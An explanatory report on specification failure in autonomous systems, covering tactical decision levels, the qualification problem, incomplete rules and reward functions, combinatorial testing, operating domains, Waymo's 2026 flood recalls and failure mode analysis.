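# Specification failure in autonomous systems: wrong tactical knowledge and the limits of designers' foresight

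## What built-in tactical knowledge is and how it can be wrong

An autonomous system is a machine that selects its own actions from what it senses, without a person deciding each one. Examples include driverless taxis and some delivery drones and air-defence weapons. Such a machine needs knowledge about how to act, such as when to yield, how much room to leave, and which approaching objects count as threats. Engineers put most of this knowledge in before release, either as rules they write by hand or as patterns a program extracts from data. Engineers use "knowledge" here to mean any stored content that determines the machine's choices, including false content, without implying that the machine has a mind.

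Regulators as well as engineers are now concerned about what happens when that content is wrong. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* explains that manufacturers will have to show that their systems handle every tactical and operational task of driving at least as safely as a competent human driver. "Tactical" and "operational" are technical terms here.

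### Three levels of decision

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided the work of a human driver into strategic, tactical and operational levels. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard known as J3016, applies the same division to automated vehicles. Strategic effort is deciding whether to make a trip, when to go and which route to take. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, which includes choosing a speed and deciding whether and when to overtake or change lanes. Operational effort is making the split-second steering and braking corrections that keep a car in its lane or avoid a sudden obstacle.

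Suppose a delivery van is double-parked in a driverless car's lane while a cyclist approaches from the other direction. The choice of this street was strategic. Whether to wait behind the van or cross the centre line to pass it is a tactical decision, and the small steering movements during the pass are operational. There is no time to ask anyone, so to make the tactical decision well, the car needs stored knowledge of how long vans tend to stay parked, how much room a cyclist needs and whether the law allows it to cross the line. Little of this knowledge is physics, and much of it is convention or a guess about what other people will do.

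The same distinction applies to military air defence. Commanders decide where to station a battery and what it should protect. When its radar picks up a fast object heading inward, the battery, or its crew if their approval is required, must make the tactical decision whether to fire within seconds. The machine's knowledge consists of the features that mark an object as hostile, such as its speed and height or the absence of a friendly identification signal. Armed forces usually use "operational" to mean the conduct of a campaign, which they place between strategy and tactics. SAE International warns that the three terms may have different meanings in other contexts.

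The boundaries between the levels are not fixed. SAE International classes detecting and responding to objects and events as both operational and tactical, and designers of early self-driving software defined the levels in their own ways. In *A Three-Level Control Architecture for Autonomous Vehicle Driving*, Miura, Ito and Shirai (1997) proposed an operational level for fast reactive control and a tactical level that picks manoeuvres by predicting the traffic from probabilistic models. In place of a strategic level, they proposed a third level that chooses which tactical planning procedure to activate. As their design shows, a tactical planner depends on its predictions of other road users, so its traffic models are as much a part of its built-in knowledge as any rule about lanes.

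These decision levels are separate from the better-known levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5, which J3016 also defines. SAE International published a revised edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026), in September with new short descriptions of the numbered levels.

### Hand-written and learned knowledge

Engineers who want a car to judge when it may overtake can write a rule, such as pulling out only if the nearest oncoming vehicle is more than twelve seconds away. Or they can collect thousands of recordings of people overtaking and have a training program adjust a neural network's numerical settings until its choices resemble the drivers'. A reviewer can read the rule and dispute the twelve seconds, but whatever information the network has about safe gaps is spread across its settings, so a reviewer has to learn about it mostly by testing the network on cases. Designers can also combine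 the two methods by writing a reward function, which is a formula that scores outcomes, and having a program find by trial and error which behaviour scores best.

Gadd, in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, traces different problems to the two sources. A vehicle with an incomplete rulebook ends up in scenarios for which nobody wrote a rule. With learned behaviour, either the training left scenarios out or the data no longer match the conditions of use, which engineers call distribution shift. A scenario that nobody recorded is perhaps much the same omission as a rule that nobody wrote. But a program with no matching rule can at least fall back on a default, such as stopping, while a network will normally produce some output for any input, and that output may not show that the input was unlike anything in training. Gadd therefore wants vehicles to detect when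 their measurements differ markedly from those they were trained on.

### Specification failure and malfunction

Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, define a specification as "a description of what a system should do", but acknowledge that what counts as one for an autonomous system is somewhat ambiguous. This report uses the term broadly, to cover all the requirements, rules, priorities, reward functions and training examples that direct what the machine does. A specification failure occurs when a machine does what people built or trained it to do, but its behaviour is harmful or unwanted because the specification was wrong or incomplete.

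Wrong tactical knowledge is different from a malfunction. SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction, judged against the design intention, that prevents the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving. One of its examples is a radar sensor that can no longer detect objects reliably, so the system slows the car and asks a person to take over. But a car might also merge in front of a city bus because its rules assume that bus drivers let merging cars in, and meet a driver who does not. If the radar detected the bus, the computer applied the rule and the brakes worked, no part of the car malfunctioned.

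Safety engineers distinguish functional safety from nominal safety. Functional safety, which the international standard ISO 26262 covers, deals with hazards from hardware and software failures. Nominal safety concerns whether the vehicle's decisions are safe when nothing has malfunctioned. Sogokon and colleagues take this distinction from researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, and classify collision avoidance as a matter of nominal safety.

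Self-diagnosis compares a component with its intended condition, and in the case of the bus everything matches. The fallback is the response that brings a vehicle to a safe stop or hands control to a person. SAE International describes it as following either a system failure or an exit from the operating domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work. A wrong rule about buses is neither of these, so the car can carry on with every check passing. Unlike a cracked sensor, which affects one vehicle, the wrong rule is in every car with the same software.

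Some cases are hard to classify as either a fault or a specification failure. If a programmer mistypes the twelve seconds as two, the result is a software fault because the code departs from the written rule. The car would behave identically if the team had agreed on two seconds, but that would be a specification failure. Lens flare, one of the sensor problems that Gadd lists, can mislead a camera that works as its maker intended. Learned systems are even harder to classify because the training examples may be the only statement of intent, in which case a network that copies a bad habit from them has followed its specification.

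### Four ways to be wrong

Built-in knowledge can be wrong in at least four ways, each with an invented example:

- A case is missing. A delivery robot has rules for red, amber and green signals, and none for a signal that has lost power.
- The content is false. A car's software stores a braking distance for wet roads that in fact holds only on dry ones.
- Two correct items conflict. One rule tells a car to clear the way for an ambulance, another forbids it to enter a junction on red, and the car is first in the queue at a red light.
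- An item was true once, and the world or the rest of the system has changed. A drone's stored stopping distance dates from before its owner fitted a heavier camera.

All four can arise when engineers translate existing law for a machine, and there are examples of each in the review by Sogokon and colleagues. One team wanted to check an unmanned aircraft against the Rules of the Air, which are about 15,000 words long. Formalising the whole text was not practically feasible, so the team put three short passages into formal logic. The rest of the rulebook was a missing case for that model.

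Two of the three passages also conflict, at least when read literally. One requires aircraft approaching each other head-on to turn right, and the other requires an aircraft near an aerodrome to make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. Two aircraft that meet head-on near an aerodrome would each have to turn both ways. A trained pilot would presumably turn right without hesitating, but a program does so only if someone has specified which rule takes priority.

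Built-in knowledge can be wrong because of how a single word is defined. German traffic law says that a driver who moves out to overtake must not endanger anyone following, and the researchers who formalised this rule had to define "endangered" precisely. If they had defined it too narrowly, a car could have obeyed the formal rule while cutting people off. A formalisation that is accurate at first can also become wrong later. Drivers owe others "reasonable care", and what counts as reasonable changes with social norms, while the software stays the same.

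The categories overlap. "Bus drivers let merging cars in" can be described as a false rule or as a decent rule with a missing exception. The label still matters because it suggests whether to delete the rule or keep it and add to it. It also affects how the error could be found in advance. A reviewer can compare two rules for conflicts and can check a braking distance on a test track. When a case is missing, the reviewer has nothing written down to check, which is why arguments that no specification is ever complete are persuasive.

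Programmers have long used the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to mean that a program that runs correctly on bad input still produces bad output. An autonomous system's input includes its rules and training examples, so a faulty rule or a faulty recorded demonstration will lead to faulty behaviour even if the system executes flawlessly.

### The digger wasp

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* illustrates fixed knowledge with digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. A female paralyses her prey, drags it to the mouth of her burrow and leaves it there while she goes inside for what looks like an inspection. She then comes out and pulls the prey in. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the textbook, she will do this dozens of times. Her routine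 assumes that prey stays where she left it, and as long as it does, her behaviour looks intelligent. When the prey is moved, she is still functioning normally, but her routine doesn't cover that case, so she repeats the same steps without getting the prey inside.

Real wasps do not always repeat the inspection. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times without any change in her behaviour. But when Fabre tested a second colony of the same species, the first wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. Around 1900 the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham moved another wasp's grasshopper four times, and on the fifth occasion she skipped the inspection. The version that cognitive scientists repeat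 comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who left out the Peckhams' contrary result even though his apparent source gave it in the same paragraph as the anecdote.

The most systematic test that Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different places around each nest. Twelve wasps repeated their visit to the nest all fifteen times. Ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in from where she had put it, five gave up looking for the prey, and four dropped out for other reasons. So the rigid behaviour is real, but fewer than half of the wasps showed it to the end. Brockmann also doubted that it was stupid. She thought the repeated re-entry was almost certainly an adaptation to the risk of prey jamming in the nest, which can easily happen when the wasp drags it in backwards.

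The textbook story oversimplifies the insect's behavior and better describes a certain kind of computer program. A machine whose knowledge is fixed at release, and which cannot detect a lack of progress, really would fetch the cricket forty times. An engineer can add a counter that breaks the loop, but only after somebody has thought of the loop. Brockmann's explanation is also a reason for engineers to be careful about deleting steps that look redundant. Such a step may guard against a problem that the observer has not met, in which case deleting it would leave that problem unhandled.

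People who build or approve autonomous systems run into such errors in a rough order. First, designers cannot list every circumstance in advance, though they can set operating limits and search for hazards. They then write the tactical rules and decide which takes priority when two conflict. Some machines instead learn their tactics from human demonstrations or by trial in simulation. Testing comes next, along with an estimate of what the tests have missed. On the road or in the air, separate safeguards limit what the machine may do, and fallback manoeuvres and human helpers take over when it cannot safely continue. After release, the work turns to monitoring and correction.

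## Why designers cannot list every circumstance

Logicians, lawyers, economists and engineers have each given reasons why designers can't fix missing cases by writing down every circumstance the machine could meet. The stronger reasons suggest that no list could be complete. Others show only that a complete list would cost more than anyone will pay, which should worry a designer less, because more money would buy a better list.

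### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wanted programs to reason about actions in formal logic. A program would store general facts and facts about the present situation as logical sentences, then deduce what would happen if it acted. In 1977 he used an old puzzle, in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a boat, to point out a difficulty. Before a program can deduce that rowing will get them across, someone has to tell it when a boat works. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However long the list grows, anyone can think of another condition. Nobody can state all the preconditions of even a simple action, a difficulty known as the qualification problem.

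A longer list can also make the program worse. Another of McCarthy's examples is a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. If an engineer adds "no potato in the tailpipe" to the conditions for starting the engine, the rule becomes more accurate, but the program must then inspect the tailpipe before it can conclude that the engine will start. It must also check every other condition on the list. A driverless car that had to rule out every conceivable obstacle before pulling away would never finish checking, so it would never move.

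The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. When a car changes lanes, the speed limit and the number of passengers stay the same. A program that works purely by deduction can't conclude this unless somebody has supplied a sentence for each fact, and the list of things that a lane change doesn't affect is endless. But designers know the general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and logicians have found compact ways to write it down. Better notation doesn't solve the qualification problem, because nobody has thought of the missing items.

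McCarthy's response was circumscription, a formal method for jumping to conclusions. The program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless its stored facts imply otherwise. It concludes that the boat will cross the river, and withdraws that conclusion if it receives information that an oar is broken. A program can therefore act on an incomplete list, but it behaves as though every unlisted obstacle were absent. Information about an obstacle helps only if some stored sentence connects the obstacle to the action. For example, a program whose camera detects a potato in a car's tailpipe still needs a stored sentence about how the potato affects the engine.

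McCarthy's examples show that success cannot be guaranteed, but people cross rivers and overtake lorries without a guarantee. A machine that works with probabilities can do the same by using a single estimate to cover all the unlisted obstacles, such as a one in ten thousand chance that braking takes longer than expected. But that estimate comes from past stops, and it may be badly wrong if the next stop is unlike them.

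### Rules and contracts

Legislators face a similar difficulty. H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, observed that law has to refer mostly to classes of people, acts and circumstances. It works only because people can generally recognise which cases belong to those classes. His example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. A bus is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car is one, and whoever wrote the rule probably never thought about toy cars.

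Hart thought that rule-makers have two handicaps. They can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Until someone brings a toy car to a park that bans vehicles, nobody has weighed the quiet of the park against a child's enjoyment. Better forecasting removes only the first handicap. A designer who predicts that a delivery robot will meet a funeral procession on the pavement still has to decide whether it should wait, and for how long.

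Learning from examples doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Hart compared a father who tells his son that men and boys must take off their hats in church with a father who takes off his own hat and tells the boy to do likewise. The second boy has to guess whether it matters which hand he uses or how quickly he moves it. Engineers who train a network on recordings of human drivers likewise leave open which details of the driving matter.

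Hart still considered rules useful. Most cases are as plain as the bus, and courts can settle the doubtful ones afterwards. How often a driverless car meets a doubtful case is an empirical question that his argument doesn't answer. Timing is the more troubling problem, because a court can take months to decide about the toy car, while a machine has to act before anyone rules on what the words meant.

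Economists have studied similar gaps in contracts. A complete contingent contract would specify the reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but real contracts specify far less. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

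Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract. Designers may overlook a circumstance, or decide that covering it would cost too much. Sometimes they know what they want but have no technique for getting a machine to learn it, much as the parties to a contract leave out terms that no court could verify. They may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". "Largely" seems right, because only the first reason is about foresight, and money or better techniques would reduce the others.

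A gap in the reward can also distort behaviour the designers did cover. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom pointed out in 1991 that paying teachers by their pupils' test scores may draw effort away from teaching that is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to driving. Designers can fairly easily reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is difficult. A strong reward for quick arrival may therefore produce a car that pushes in. To prevent that, designers may have to weaken the part of the reward they can measure well.

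People cope with incomplete contracts better than machines do. If a robot's reward counts only the boxes it carries across a room, and somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock the vase over. A worker paid by the box will walk round the vase even if her contract doesn't mention it, because she would be ashamed to break it and her employer might charge her for it or dismiss her. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can infer implied terms by predicting what a community would condemn. They doubt that anyone could write the norms in directly, because so much depends on context. For example, if the boxes hold urgent supplies for trauma patients, nobody will mind a broken vase unless the patients regard it as sacred.

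That was in 2018, and a current language model could probably find the right answer from a written description of the room. A robot that relied on such a model would still need to detect the vase and include it in the description. A car at speed would also have far less time to consult the model.

### Decisions made in advance

The worker with the boxes can decide about the vase when she sees it. Héder (2020) argues in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences* that when a car has no driver, its designers have to make this kind of decision beforehand. He calls the resulting problem the design-time knowledge gap.

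Héder mainly criticizes the Moral Machine, an online survey from the MIT Media Lab in which people have made more than 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should hit. Each question presents two outcomes as certain. Designers never have that certainty, because they don't know which situations will arise, how accurately the car will perceive them or how the people involved will react. A pedestrian, for example, may jump in the direction the car swerves.

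Designers also can't fully predict the machine itself. Computers slow their processors when they get hot, so a car might recognise the same scene better on a cool day than on a warm one. In another of Héder's examples, two cars are identical except that one is bright yellow and the other pale grey. If pedestrians notice the grey car less, it will have more accidents, although nobody on the software team would have thought of paint as part of the driving system. This is a thought experiment, and Héder has no accident data for it. Still, a complete list of circumstances would have to cover the machine's own properties as well as its surroundings, and designers can't deduce which of those properties will matter.

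A driverless car computes each manoeuvre on the spot from what its sensors detect, so Héder goes too far when he writes that every moral decision must happen at design time. Designers fix the method and the standards for comparing manoeuvres, which is less work than deciding each case. A rule about how much room to leave a cyclist, for example, applies even on streets that nobody on the team has visited. Updates and remote staff also return some decisions to people who know more than the designers did. But the standards themselves can still be wrong for circumstances the designers didn't foresee. A human driver can abandon a standard that obviously doesn't fit, for instance by mounting an empty pavement to let a fire engine through, while a machine can do so only if its designers have made some provision for it.

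He himself recommends only that designers repeatedly try out different versions of a system with people around it and find out which versions those people feel able to predict. He expects untested cases to still produce surprises.

### Counting combinations

Even designers who could name every relevant factor would face too many combinations to list. Suppose twenty factors describe a traffic scene, such as the light, the rain, the road surface and the speed of the car in front, and each factor takes one of five values. There are 5^20 different scenes, or about 9.5 × 10^13. A simulator that ran a million scenes a second would need about three years to run them all. With thirty factors there are about 9.3 × 10^20 scenes, and the same simulator would need about 30 million years. Faster computers help little, because a simulator a thousand times faster could cover only four more factors in the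 same time.

Richard Kuhn and his colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, respond to this by pointing out that most software failures depend on only a few factors at once. If a car fails whenever it is raining and the lane markings are worn, a tester can expose the fault with a single scene that has both conditions, whatever values the other eighteen factors take. Each scene also tests many combinations. *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) gives a small example of a system with four yes-or-no factors, which has 16 possible tests and 24 possible pairs of values. Four tests cover 19 of the pairs, and two more well-chosen tests would cover the rest.

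The saving is much greater in the traffic example. There are 4,845 ways to pick four factors out of twenty, and each set of four can take 5^4 = 625 combinations of values, which makes about three million combinations to cover. Each scene covers 4,845 of them, so in the ideal case 625 scenes would be enough. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that a real set of tests may be two or three times the ideal size, which here means fewer than 2,000 scenes. For all combinations of six factors, the ideal is 15,625 scenes, and the same rough rule gives fewer than 50,000. The simulator that needed three years could run 50,000 scenes in about a twentieth of a second.

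Kuhn and colleagues based their claim on 329 error reports from a large NASA data-management system, which they compared with earlier studies of other software. One of those studies analysed 109 medical-device recalls that were described in enough detail. Testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97 per cent of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. Kuhn reported in 2024 that he and his colleagues had still not seen a failure that needed more than six.

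The results were less encouraging for the Remote Agent, the closest case to an autonomous system in the comparison. This program planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Tests of all pairs of inputs found over 80 per cent of the bugs that affected whether its planner reached a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

The arithmetic proves that nobody can test every scene, but the untested scenes may not be very dangerous. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* adds that covering all combinations of four to six factors still doesn't guarantee finding every defect. Driving also lacks several of the conditions under which the method works well.

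The tester has to know the factors. A specialist interviewed in DDJ's *Conversations*, from the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, called this a requirement of the method. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes a fatal crash of a Tesla running on its driver-assistance software, in which four factors coincided: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Kuhn's method can easily handle four factors. But a tester would have had to list the height and angle of trucks beforehand, and engineers often learn that such a factor matters only by investigating the crash.

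Many factors in traffic also vary continuously. Testers sort them into classes, such as light, moderate and heavy rain, and assume that one value can represent the whole class. They may therefore miss a failure at 52 kilometres per hour if the car copes at 40 and 60. The order of events matters too. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may be less effective for real-time software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, which are common in tactical driving. For example, a cyclist's look back gives drivers warning of a swerve only if it comes before the swerve.

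It is also unclear whether the limit of six factors holds for learned behaviour, since Kuhn and colleagues compared failure records from conventional software. NIST calls testing systems that contain neural networks an unsolved problem. It notes that most developers have relied on long periods of driving, which has its own statistical limits.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva, Hartung et al., 2026) provides some encouraging evidence. Arif and colleagues tested classifiers, programs that sort images or text into categories, on inputs altered in one or two ways, for example by blurring or brightening a picture. They used the results to train a second model to predict how often the classifiers would be right after three or four alterations together. Over five tasks, the predicted average was off by less than 7 per cent. But an average can be accurate while the prediction for one deadly combination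 is far off, and sorting pictures is simpler than choosing a manoeuvre. Arif and colleagues give the example of a lane detector that copes with fog and with motion blur separately but fails when the two occur together.

To find specification failures, the tester must also know what the machine should have done in each scene. A collision is easy to recognise as a failure. But if the tester judges the car by the same rules it follows, which assume that bus drivers let it in, and the simulated bus drivers all brake, the car will pass in every combination of weather and light.

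### How often specification is to blame

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, assigned a primary cause to each of 34 incidents involving control systems, the equipment that runs industrial machinery and processes. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints this 1995 analysis unchanged. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a notice for facilities managers, gives the share of incidents attributed to each cause, from which the approximate numbers can be calculated.

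| Primary cause | Share | Incidents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification is clearly the largest category, but the 44 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 30 to 60 per cent. They probably weren't, since HSE wanted case studies that would teach readers about preventable defects. Someone also had to choose one primary cause for each incident, and an investigator who looks hard enough can describe many design errors as things the specification should have forbidden.

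In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, examined errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She counted an error as safety-related if its effects could be significant or catastrophic, which gave 87 errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. Most commonly, these errors arose because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because developers had misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the system.

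Lutz counted errors that engineers caught before the software went into service. Her sample therefore leaves out the errors that testing missed, which matter most to someone approving a machine for release. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers of complicated or embedded systems, especially spacecraft, continue to discover requirements during and after deployment.

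None of the systems in these studies learned its behaviour from data, and a factory controller or a space probe encounters far fewer strangers than a car does, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to driverless vehicles. The studies show that specification errors were common even in fairly closed settings, where designers had a better chance of foreseeing what would happen. They don't show that the errors were unavoidable. According to HSE, straightforward precautions could have prevented the incidents it studied. If so, many of those specifications were incomplete because their writers took too little care, and more effort would have improved them.

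### Responding to classes of situation

People don't have a complete list of circumstances either. When a tsunami hit Japan in 2011, drivers who met the wave made U-turns and drove away, though presumably few had ever learned a traffic rule about tsunamis. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Expecting the Unexpected* to argue that a machine can handle events its designers never predicted, provided it has adequate responses to broad classes of situation.

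Marron and colleagues accept that prediction will fail. People will invent new objects after the machine leaves the factory, customers will use it in places its developers never considered, and attackers will look for whatever the developers missed. Marron and colleagues would still build in rules such as "when sensing danger, get away" and "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers would then define separately which sensor readings count as danger and what getting away involves for that machine. For a car on a motorway, slowing down means reducing speed, while for a delivery vehicle in a factory yard it may mean stopping at once.

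Some of their other proposals are also general. A factory vehicle that finds an unknown object in its way could nudge it to check whether it is an empty cardboard box. A machine could keep track of its history and try something different when it returns to an earlier state, which would break a loop like the digger wasp's. A car whose lane is empty while the next lane is full of queuing vehicles should probably join the queue, because the other drivers may know that the empty lane is blocked.

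This is a serious objection to the demand for a complete list, because a small number of general responses might deal acceptably with a very large number of unlisted events. Law works in a similar way on Hart's account, but only if people can recognise a case as an instance of the class. Marron and colleagues define something as unexpected if the system has no representation of its class, or can't match it to the class while running. A rule about slowing down works when the machine detects that it has failed to find a match, but not when it matches the object to the wrong class or misses it altogether. In the crash with the white truck, the car never braked, so it did not respond as if faced with something it couldn't identify.

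The general response may also be wrong. Slowing down makes sense in fog but is dangerous on a level crossing, and the motorists in Japan needed to get away quickly. A car that joins queues may end up waiting behind a row of parked vehicles. Designers therefore still have to foresee where each response is unsafe, although those cases should be far fewer than all the things that could happen.

Marron and colleagues drew their principles from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop, and report no trials on actual machines. A response such as slowing down would probably be good enough much more often in some places than in others. A delivery vehicle moving at walking pace through a factory yard can stop almost anywhere without harming anyone, but stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway could cause a crash.

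## Setting the operating limits and searching for hazards

Designers who can't list every circumstance a machine might encounter can still restrict the conditions in which it operates. If they confine a delivery vehicle to a factory yard, it will never encounter level crossings or motorway traffic, so they don't have to write rules for them. Engineers set these limits, called the operating domain, early because the hazard analysis, tests and approval all refer to them.

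### Writing an operating domain

The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), provides a vocabulary for operating domains and sorts their conditions into three groups. Scenery covers everything with a fixed location, such as junctions, lane markings and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include weather, light and the quality of the vehicle's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

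ISO wants developers to give each limit an objective measure. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, the domain should specify rainfall below 2.5 millimetres an hour. Limits can depend on each other, so a vehicle might have a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. They can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

In this format, an omission counts as permission. A developer who names a general condition accepts every variety of it, and one who names a zone accepts everything inside it that is not explicitly excluded. So "rainfall" with no stated intensity includes a cloudburst, and a boundary around a city includes every underpass that floods. An operating domain can therefore miss cases, just as a rulebook can. ISO acknowledges that no practical definition will cover everything where the vehicle operates, and asks for vehicles that can carry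 out a fallback manoeuvre when they leave their domain.

The vehicle has to compare current conditions with its operating limits to detect when it is leaving them. A rainfall limit of 2.5 millimetres an hour is useless if neither the vehicle nor its dispatcher can measure rain. The vehicle should also detect that it is approaching a limit while there is still time to respond, although this ISO standard does not include detailed requirements for monitoring. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, suggest designing for a somewhat wider domain than the one in which people expect to use the machine. They add that checking whether a domain is right remains "an open research question".

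### A narrow domain or a useful machine

Keeping robotaxis off the road whenever it rains protects them from floods but makes them unavailable when many people want a ride. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, makes this point in TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. He considers a pause in bad weather responsible in the short term, but says a taxi service must eventually work in it because the rest of the world keeps running.

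Smith was commenting on a series of flood incidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). TTNews reported that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio. Waymo recalled all 3,791 driving systems of the two affected generations and estimated that every one had the defect.

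Waymo did not give a cause in its filing. But the car detected the water and slowed, so a wrong tactical response is a more likely cause than a broken sensor. If so, this was a specification failure of the kind that self-diagnosis would not detect.

Waymo responded on the same day by shrinking the operating domain. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more conditions with a high risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. Shrinking the domain was much quicker than changing how the cars respond to water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy on 11 May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). NHTSA records that Waymo also restricted freeway driving as a stopgap in a recall over closed construction zones.

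The new limit failed a month later. On 20 May another unoccupied Waymo car drove into flood water in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to help decide where and when its cars may drive. The water arrived before any alert and, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, before any of the company's internal triggers took effect. The next day Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had already paused service in San Antonio.

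Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, was in a Waymo during the same storm, and her car got stuck three times. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), she says the car first got stuck when it pulled over for safety into a church car park that was under water. Later it took the deeper of two lanes under a bridge, while other cars were getting through in the shallower one. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main. The interim remedy is weak here because its limit depends largely on predicting rain, and a burst main can flood a road on a dry day.

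Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September, after updating its software to detect flood water better and adjust its navigation (CultureMap San Antonio, *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident*, 2026). On 18 November a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere in the city said that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). Stopping short of the water is much safer than driving into it, but it is still a mistake if the car blocks the way out for everyone else.

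### Failure mode analysis

Hazard analysis is a structured pre-release search for ways the machine could cause harm. One of the oldest methods is failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set out in a written procedure in 1949. Analysts list the parts of the system, then the ways each part could fail, then the effect of each failure on the whole system.

Suppose analysts are examining the rear door sensor of a driverless taxi. If the sensor sticks at "closed", the taxi might pull away while a passenger is still getting out. The analysts might ask for a second sensor, or for a camera that checks the first.

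Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the scores. If the stuck sensor gets 9, 3 and 5, the product is 135, and the team deals with it before any failure that scores 80. But multiplying can give a severe failure the same score as a minor one. Scores of 10, 2 and 3 multiply to 60, as do 3, 4 and 5, although the first failure may kill someone and the second may only annoy them. American and German car-industry bodies therefore replaced the multiplication in their joint 2019 handbook with a table that puts severity first.

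The method suits hardware well, since engineers usually have a complete list of parts and long experience of how each one breaks. But it can miss hazards that arise when every part works. Suppose the door sensor works and the passenger's coat is caught in the closed door. If the taxi's rule is to pull away once the door has closed, it will drag the passenger along. Such omissions may be common, judging by how many of HSE's incidents began with an inadequate specification.

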